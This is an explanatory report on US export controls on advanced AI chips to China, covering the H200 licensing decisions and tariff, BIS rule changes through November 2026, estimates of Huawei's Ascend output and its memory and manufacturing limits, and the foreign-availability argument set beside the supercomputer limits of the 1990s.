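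On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent. He said he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively. He offered the same terms to AMD, Intel and other American companies. He justified the policy by saying it would support jobs, strengthen American manufacturing and benefit taxpayers.

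The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave different reasons when it carried out the decision on January 15, 2026. In the rule, it called the change necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in the accompanying press release that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". In its explanation of the rule, BIS did not mention Huawei, the truce or the 25 percent, and it cited no measurements of how technology had changed. The H200's speed had not changed since its launch two years earlier, but American buyers had moved on to Blackwell chips. BIS had in effect returned to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

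The regulations already allowed case-by-case review where a foreign-made item outside the license requirement performed the same function. BIS could have tried to show that Huawei's chips met this test. Instead it wrote a new paragraph for chips below the January limits that requires no finding about foreign chips, which is relevant to the argument from Chinese competition.

Congress was uneasy about the rule. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that a global memory shortage might make the rule's supply conditions hard to meet. The House Foreign Affairs Committee soon approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require a certification to Congress 30 days before BIS could license such chips.

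### How a share of sales became an import tariff

The August and December announcements raised the same legal problem. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) points out that the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. The Constitution also bars any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a harbor charge was invalid under that clause for exporters because it depended on the value of their cargo and not on their use of the port. A payment of 15 percent of revenue has the same weakness, since it also depends on the value of the goods.

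The government could point out that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, and that it could have refused the licenses altogether. It could also argue that chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China are not exports from any American state. But the companies' consent does not clearly solve the statutory problem, since the Act makes no exception for companies willing to pay. The dispute was unlikely to reach a court quickly, because the two companies best placed to sue wanted the licenses.

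The White House acknowledged in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the revenue-sharing payment. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment and warned that a request for a share of revenue could expose the company to lawsuits.

In January 2026 the administration found another route. On January 14, the day before the H200 rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff under Section 232 of the *Trade Expansion Act of 1962*, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) sets out its terms. The tariff applies only to chips, and products containing them, in two narrow ranges:

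- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. The H200 falls in this range.
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s. AMD's MI325X falls in this one.

The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector. The duty therefore falls mainly on companies that import these chips to send them abroad. Licensed H200s must pass through the United States because BIS requires that they be tested there. Under US customs law, importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out such refunds.

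Both law firms infer that the tariff is linked to Trump's 25 percent. The inference is strong because the rate is the same, the two measures came a day apart, and the ranges fit the two chips that BIS had named as examples. The tariff also does little to protect American chipmakers, the usual purpose of an import duty, because most domestic buyers are exempt.

The tariff is legally safer than a share of revenue because Congress has authorized duties on imports. An exporter could still challenge it by arguing that a duty falling almost entirely on goods bound for China is in effect a tax on exports. An importer might also avoid the duty. Pillsbury notes that customs law allows some goods to enter duty-free under a temporary bond for testing before they leave again. Even when the duty applies, Customs calculates it from the value declared on import, so it may not come to 25 percent of what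 the Chinese customer pays.

### Repairing the rules in 2026

In its May 31, 2026 guidance, BIS settled whether the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied, but it set no new limit. As Crowell & Moring (2026) explain, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement for the upper class of chips into a different section of the regulations and merged it with the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement a year before the guidance, some exporters were unsure whether the older one had lapsed too.

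After more than a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies had applied throughout, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. For the time being, the Bureau did not require genuine data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. In the same rulemaking, it added license requirements for five more countries and for data centers that serve Chinese companies. BIS said it was bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

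The gap went back to at least January 2009, when BIS decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export, a position it confirmed in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The stated aim had also grown since 2022. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which BIS wrote that it wanted to hinder companies from countries of concern in using American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The passage covers commercial model developers as well as weapons laboratories.

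As of early December 2026, the November rule was the latest change to the limits. BIS is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027, and may revise it. Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China by then, but BIS had not withdrawn the January policy. Members of Congress were pressing for tighter controls. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, Chairman Tim Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

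### Which reasons are on record

Most of the decisions had more than one cause. The table separates what officials have said from what observers have concluded.

| Cause | Decisions | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a gap | October 2023, December 2024, January 2025, May 2026, November 2026 | BIS described the gaps in its rules and guidance | Little |
| Responding to technology | H20 requirement, H200 rule | Kessler said that controls should evolve with technology | That the H20's value for running models led to the ban |
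| Bargaining with Beijing | H20 reversal, suspension of the ownership rule, H200 sales | Lutnick and Bessent linked the H20 to trade talks; the White House listed the suspension | That H200 sales were part of the price of the truce |
| Raising revenue | The 15 and 25 percent payments | Trump announced both | That the import tariff exists to collect the 25 percent |
| Company lobbying | End of the Diffusion Rule, H20 reversal, H200 sales | The protests and Huang's meetings took place | How far they changed the outcome |
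| Scandal | November 2026 rule | The rule followed Huang's resignation by days | That the scandal determined its timing |

BIS has usually explained why it tightened the limits, with the H20 notice as the main exception. The reasons for relaxing them are harder to establish, because Trump and his officials announced most of those decisions informally and gave conflicting explanations.

The difference between the chips probably explains why the US approved sales of the H200 to China but not the B30A. The H200 was a generation old, while the B30A was a cut-down version of the newest design. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the H200 decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, but that order of events doesn't show what caused the decision. Nvidia also wanted to sell the B30A in the same months, and Trump refused, so neither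 the company's access to him nor the wish for good relations with China can explain both decisions.

The scandal of November 2026 concerned Huang's ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned as chief executive in the week before BIS released the rule and was back in the post by the December hearing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), also saw the influence of the "Jensen Huang saga".

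The scandal does more to explain the rule's timing than its content. The rule is 132 pages long, so officials are unlikely to have drafted it in a few days. Lawyers had expected such a measure, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access.

Relations with Beijing may explain some of the earlier delay. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump then suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But BIS released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. By then, waiting had evidently become a greater political risk than endangering the truce.

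### The newest chips

The government is not known to have licensed Nvidia's newest generation of data center chips for China at any point during these changes. Trump said in December 2025 that neither Blackwell nor Rubin, the generation after it, was part of the H200 deal. BIS then set the January limits too low even for the B30A and kept the presumption of denial for everything above them. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026 still described sales of the most advanced chips to China as banned. BIS does not publish individual license decisions, so the evidence comes from officials, companies and the press.

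The statement is true of licenses but not of all sales. The H800 and H20 needed no license at first, and both belonged to Hopper, then Nvidia's newest generation. Nvidia later sold some Blackwell gaming and workstation processors in China without a license too. Since August 2022, Washington has consistently withheld the newest data center chip at full strength. It has been much less consistent about how far China's best legal purchase should lag behind that chip.

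## How good are Huawei's AI chips, and how many can it make?

Huawei's newest AI chip does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei's output for the year would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei executives say they cannot make enough chips even for customers in China.

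### Chip against chip

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which joins two large dies in one package. In 2026 Huawei replaced it with the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for "prefill", the stage in which a language model reads a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has much faster memory and is meant for training and for "decode", the stage in which a model writes its answer piece by piece.

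| Chip | First year | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 12,032 | 0.76 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 8,000 | 0.51 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 8,000 | 0.51 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 1 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 1 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 2.3 | 8,000 |

The 950's figures are the ones Huawei announced, as listed in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The 910C's figures come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The H100-equivalents follow Epoch AI's method, which compares chips at 8-bit precision. The 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit format, so it is compared at 16-bit precision.

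The 950 has a lower TPP than the chip it replaces, so the B300's lead over Huawei's best chip grew from about 4.5 times to nearly 7 times without any improvement by Nvidia. Some of that lead comes from the B300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the B300 is about 4.5 times as fast as the 950. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth. The 950DT has more than the H100, less than the H200, and half as much as the B300.

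Huawei's chips also cost less. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that the company has since raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent. If Epoch AI's $20,000 was right before the increase, the 950DT now provides over a third less bandwidth per dollar than the B300. The price of the cheaper 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to over 80,000 yuan (roughly $11,000) by the autumn.

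#### Software

Developers usually get a smaller share of peak speed from Huawei's chips than from Nvidia's. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C delivered 60 percent of an H100's performance, compared with 76 percent based on its specifications. Much of the difficulty comes from CANN, the software that connects AI programs to Huawei's chips. Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, is more than a decade older. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported developers' complaints that CANN was unstable, poorly documented and prone to crashes. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

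The gap has probably narrowed since then. Huawei gave the 950 hardware support for the execution model that CUDA is built on, even though this took up space on a smaller die. DeepSeek has released software that lets programmers use one interface for both Huawei and Nvidia chips. Huawei says customers have trained more than 40 models on its systems, and that it is talking with Chinese developers about large-scale training on the 950DT in 2027. In September 2026, however, leading Chinese laboratories still did most of their training on Nvidia chips and used domestic ones mainly to run finished models.

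### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its rotating chairman Eric Xu has said this lets the company compete with Nvidia on whole systems, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. Nvidia's standard system puts 72 chips in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed for 8,192 Ascend 950s. The SuperPoD has 128 racks of processors and covers about 1,000 square metres, according to TahawulTech's *Huawei details Global AI Computing Roadmap*.

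These systems use a lot of electricity. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, the chips in a CloudMatrix 384 have about 1.8 times the 16-bit speed of 72 Nvidia B200s but draw about 3.7 times the power. Each calculation therefore takes roughly twice as much energy, before counting the switches and optical links between racks. China can probably supply the extra power more easily than most countries because it has plenty of generating capacity.

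Needing more chips makes a Huawei cluster harder to keep running. A job that occupies 10,000 Nvidia B300s would need about 45,000 Ascend 950s at 8-bit precision. If every chip failed once in five years on average, the Nvidia cluster would lose one about every four hours and the Huawei cluster about one an hour. Each failure can stop a training run and force it to restart from its last saved state. Optical modules and switches also fail, and Huawei needs more of them. Huawei says its newest optical design lets a module fail without ruining the AI chip beside it.

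Distance between chips may be the bigger problem for performance. In Nvidia's rack, all the chips can exchange data with each other simultaneously at full speed, 900 GB/s in each direction. Huawei achieved this for the CloudMatrix too, at about 400 GB/s, but not for the 8,192-chip SuperPoD. The SuperPoD has 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a group and 8 groups, and data moving between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei's advertised speed is the rate at which one chip can send data into the network, so it doesn't measure how quickly the data reaches another chip.

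This design suits the many large models that consist of hundreds of "experts", small networks of which only a few handle any given piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips reduces the load on each chip, and most of the messages between chips are tiny. Xu says Huawei leads the world in linking chips. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area, but notes that the company has not published the measurements needed to judge how well its largest systems perform.

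Large systems also use up scarce chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 full SuperPoDs. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000, equal to about half that output, in a data center in Inner Mongolia.

### SMIC's manufacturing limits

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows the finest details. Only ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It can print details finer than one exposure allows by splitting a layer's pattern among several masks and printing them one after another. This technique, called multipatterning, takes more machine time, and each extra step can introduce misalignments and defects.

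SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin generation fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead through 2030, because SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 percent.

A designer can compensate with a bigger die, but at a cost in yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is approximately:

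yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per unit area, and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone-chip dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work.

For the 950, Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, this would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many good ones. Although each 950 has only two-thirds of the 910C's TPP, a wafer would produce about twice as much computing power. Real yields may be higher, because manufacturers can save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts. McGuire read the drop in TPP as a possible sign of trouble at SMIC. It may also have been a sensible way to get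 more computing power from each wafer despite that trouble.

Equipment controls have limited the quality of SMIC's chips more than the quantity. SMIC stockpiled machines before new rules took effect, and some of the DUV models that China could still buy can be used to make advanced chips. In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 80,000 in 2027 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025). It expected SMIC to soon have more than enough capacity for Huawei's AI chips. But Huawei executive Richard Yu said in autumn 2026 that China's advanced factories could not supply both the company's phones and its AI chips.

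Until recently Huawei did not have to rely on SMIC, because it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through an intermediary, in violation of the export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for over 1.4 million 910Cs, although Huawei used some in the single-die 910B. Patel and colleagues attributed much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 to this stock, which they expected to run out by mid-2026.

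### The memory shortage

Huawei had a stock of foreign HBM too. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the December 2024 control took full effect, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the control's announcement and the compliance date. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the total was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

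China's main replacement supplier of HBM is CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimated that HBM took up only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. They expected HBM to reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Many of these wafers go to waste, partly because one cracked or warped die can spoil a whole HBM stack. Wang and colleagues assumed that about 35 percent of CXMT's HBM3 dies were usable and that 70 percent of the stacks survived assembly. That gives a combined yield of only about 25 percent, for a generation of memory that SK Hynix and Samsung have already moved beyond. Inexperience and limits on equipment may be among the causes.

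CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit its HBM production. A wafer of ordinary memory yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a global shortage has made ordinary memory extremely profitable. CXMT's plan for spending the money from its stock market listing did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expected its HBM production to grow because they thought the government would press the company to put national needs ahead of profit.

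Huawei partly avoided the shortage with the 950PR. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* reports that the company described the chip's memory as in-house HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the slower and cheaper kind used in phones and laptops. The 950PR has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth, and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. CXMT can make LPDDR in large quantities.

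### Rebuilding the 2026 estimate

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column below multiplies Epoch's unit figures by the H100-equivalents given earlier.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 |
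| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 867,000 |

The total is within 2 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output at 5.9 million chips, or about 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip has more than six times the computing power of Huawei's. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the total computing power of Huawei's chips is at most 6 percent of Nvidia's.

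The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte, and called the result highly speculative. But if no smuggled HBM reached Huawei in either year, the total would fall by only about 230,000 chips. The number of 950PRs, which comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, affects the total more. Epoch AI checked that number against CXMT's capacity. The Wall Street Journal has separately reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026.

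Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips would use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Measured by total memory bandwidth, it would reach about 3 percent in 2028.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In June 2025 the Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. If so, the official figure was too low by a factor of at least four.

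Private analysts made the same kind of mistake. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, cited a Huawei target of 400,000 chips and added that actual production might be lower. In December, McGuire used 400,000 as the median case and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one, calling the latter double the highest public estimate. But three months earlier, Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 after tracing the foreign dies and memory that Huawei had stockpiled.

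Those stockpiles probably explain most of the error. An analyst who counted only what SMIC and CXMT could make would have arrived at a low number. The Commerce Department may have meant only domestic capacity, which would make its figure more defensible but still a poor guide to how many chips Chinese buyers would receive. An official estimate is of limited use unless officials state whether it includes stockpiled and smuggled parts, and how uncertain it is. The department also runs the controls, so it has an interest in the answer, as Nvidia and Huawei do.

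Patel and colleagues underestimated how many Ascends Huawei would make in 2026. They expected fewer than a million because Huawei's foreign HBM would run out, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Ten days later, Huawei announced the 950PR, which uses a different kind of memory, and they did not foresee how many chips Huawei would build around it. They were roughly right about the HBM shortage, since their estimate that Chinese HBM could support 250,000 to 300,000 chips is close to Epoch AI's 240,000.

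None of these errors changes the comparison with Nvidia very much. McGuire assumed Huawei would make one million chips in 2026 in the median case and two million in the aggressive case, split evenly between the 910C and the 950. That comes to about 630,000 and 1.27 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 falls between them. Even in the aggressive case, McGuire put Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Huawei's computing power would still be small next to Nvidia's if it doubled, but the extra chips matter a good deal to the Chinese companies that get them.

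### Huawei's account

Huawei published its first long-term chip roadmap in September 2025 and accelerated part of it a year later. *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (Caixin Global, 2025) gives the original dates. *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026) gives the new dates, which the Ukrainian outlet took from a Reuters report.

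| Chip | Plan in September 2025 | Plan in September 2026 | 8-bit speed announced in 2025 (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 960DT in early 2027, 960PR in the third quarter | 2,000 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 980 | None | 2029 | None given |

If Huawei keeps to the new dates and the old specifications, the 960DT will have slightly more computing power than the H200 and twice its memory bandwidth. McGuire had not expected a Huawei chip to surpass the H200 until the end of 2027. McGuire and Epoch AI both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, assuming the 950 would still be Huawei's best. With the 960DT as Huawei's best chip, Nvidia's would be about nine times as powerful.

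Launching the 960 earlier would do less for total output. The 960 has twice the computing power of a 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory, but it also needs twice as much memory. As long as HBM supply limits production, Huawei would make about half as many chips and end up with the same total computing power. Customers would benefit because each job would need fewer chips and links.

Xu also said in the autumn of 2026 that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. According to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, from the finance outlet 金角财经 (2026), he based this on the data available to Huawei and gave no market shares or method. The claim is plausible, since Nvidia could legally sell very little there. But even if Ascend leads in current sales, Nvidia may still have more chips installed, because Chinese companies had bought its products in large numbers for years.

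In the same remarks, Xu admitted that supply fell far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. Huawei has put off a full launch abroad because of the shortage. Xu told journalists that global supply and demand for AI chips would balance around 2029, and that China might take longer, according to 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026). A company trying to win customers has little reason to invent a shortage, and the price increases support his account. Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) also supports it, reporting in August that even the older chip had sold out.

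### Other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei is the largest of several Chinese AI chip designers. Cambricon, whose customers include ByteDance, is probably its strongest domestic rival. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate China's AI server market. Baidu and Alibaba also design chips, partly for their own data centers, and Biren and Iluvatar CoreX sell theirs to other companies.

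Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's AI computing power and these companies make the rest. On that assumption, all Chinese makers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 5 percent of Nvidia's output. These companies also compete with Huawei for scarce parts. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as its rivals grow.

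Biren's BR100 shows that a good chip design is of little use without a factory to make it. When it came out in 2022, the BR100 was on paper the fastest AI chip on the market, slightly ahead of the H100 in 16-bit calculations. But Biren had designed it for TSMC's process and could not have it made there after the export restrictions. The chip never reached large-scale production.

### What could overturn the forecasts

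More memory could raise Huawei's chip output soonest. CXMT could double its HBM output from the same number of wafers if it raised its yield from 25 to 50 percent, and the government could order it to convert more production lines to HBM. Epoch AI tested an optimistic case in which China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. In that case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Even with that large increase, Huawei would make less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

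With more memory, Huawei would also be limited more by its weak processors. Epoch AI calculates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together give it nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11 times and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 times, for a total gap of about 100 times. From then on, Huawei would gain more from better processors than from more memory.

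A Chinese EUV machine would remove the main obstacle to better processors. Yu said in 2026 that such machines were still in development, and Epoch AI does not expect them to affect production until after 2030. Even with a working prototype, SMIC would still need many reliable machines and a new manufacturing process before Huawei could order chips in volume.

Huawei is trying to get around the problem by stacking one layer of logic on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips, and reports that the first has 54 percent more transistors per unit area and uses 41 percent less power. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. A two-layer stack works only if both dies work, so a yield of 70 percent per die becomes 49 percent for the stack, and a yield of 12 percent becomes less than 2 percent.

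Huawei does not plan to use this stacking method in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced dies in 2028. Stacking appeals to Huawei because export controls don't cover most of the machines that align and bond the layers, so it can still buy them. The controls do cover some of the tools for making vertical connections through the silicon, and Huawei will need more of these connections if it goes beyond two layers.

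## Should the limit rise as a rival's own chips improve?

Banning the sale of a chip only costs the seller money if the buyer can get enough equally good chips from somebody else. People often give this as a reason to raise American limits as Huawei's chips improve, and the argument is sound in principle. In 2026, it applies to some American chips if we consider only quality, but to hardly any if we also consider quantity.

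### The claim that China has equals

*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a moderate version of the argument. Its authors write that controls matter only while the United States and its allies have chips that China wants and needs. Chinese products that are "nearly as good" could satisfy Chinese customers and fund further research, while American and allied companies lose revenue that would have paid for their own research.

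Others have claimed that Chinese chips already equal American ones and that the controls have therefore failed. In 2025 Jensen Huang called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a remark that McGuire disputes at length in the ChinaTalk interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Smith and Burack (2025) countered in *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* that no company had yet challenged Nvidia in design or TSMC in manufacturing.

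Much of the evidence from CSIS concerns Huawei's phones, an efficient model from DeepSeek, and laboratory transistors made of new materials. These examples show that Chinese engineers are good at working around shortages, but none of them is an AI chip that a Chinese data center can order in bulk.

### The legal test applied to Huawei

US export law has a test for claims of this kind, called foreign availability. According to a summary by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, an item met the test in the Export Administration Act of 1979 if a controlled country could get it without restriction from outside the United States, in enough quantity and of comparable enough quality to make the control ineffective. Congress replaced most of that act in 2018, but the export regulations still test for comparable quality, availability in fact and sufficient quantity.

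GAO noted that people sometimes use "foreign availability" to refer to a country's own production, which does not meet all the criteria of the Export Administration Act of 1979. It makes little difference to a Chinese buyer whether a chip comes from a domestic or foreign supplier, so it is fair to apply the test to Huawei as if it were foreign.

On paper, Huawei has matched the quality of Nvidia's H20. The Ascend 950 has more than three times the H20's TPP, and the 950DT version has the same memory bandwidth. But the 950DT has only half the H200's TPP and somewhat less bandwidth, and it is much further behind the B300. Huawei's weaker software makes these gaps larger in practice.

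Whether Huawei's Ascend chips are available in fact is harder to judge. A Chinese company needs no American license to buy them, but it may have to wait because Huawei cannot meet demand. Part of the supply has also depended on Huawei's stock of foreign dies and memory, so that part is weak evidence of what China can keep making.

Huawei falls short most clearly on quantity. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese AI chipmakers together will produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. McGuire calculated in the ChinaTalk interview that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to equal Nvidia's output in 2027. On assumptions he considered generous, making them would take 11 million wafers a year, while TSMC's entire production is about 17 million. Huawei has since moved up the release of its Ascend 960, but even if Nvidia's best chip is only nine times as powerful as the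 960, Huawei would need nearly 70 million chips.

However, Huawei would meet the law's standard without matching Nvidia if it made enough chips that American ones added little. McGuire himself said that if China could fill its own demand for computing power, "it would be a different conversation".

How many chips China must be able to make before a control stops working depends on what the control is for. A weapons laboratory may need only a few thousand chips, and Huawei can already supply those. The availability argument is therefore much stronger against the military reasons BIS gave in 2022 than against the aim of keeping a lead in AI, where every additional chip helps.

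The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can review applications case by case if a foreign-made item "performs the same function." This clause is far looser than the three-part test because it mentions neither quality nor quantity. Almost any AI chip performs the same function as another, so the clause gives BIS a reason to consider an application but little help in deciding it.

### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

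The United States has moved a performance limit many times before. In the 1990s it controlled exports of powerful computers by their peak speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and raised the limit as ordinary processors improved. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the changes in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for the Congressional Research Service. The figures below from 1996 onward apply to China, Russia, India and similar countries.

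| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The 1996 reform sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in the first tier, chiefly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license. The second tier covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. China was in the third tier, along with about 50 countries that posed a risk of weapons proliferation or diversion. Exports to the fourth tier, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, were practically banned.

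#### How the Stanford study set a limit

The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned a study from Stanford University to help them set the limits. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) reasoned that a limit on computer exports is justified only if three premises hold: some important military problems require powerful computers, some hostile countries are able to work on those problems, and the computers can be controlled.

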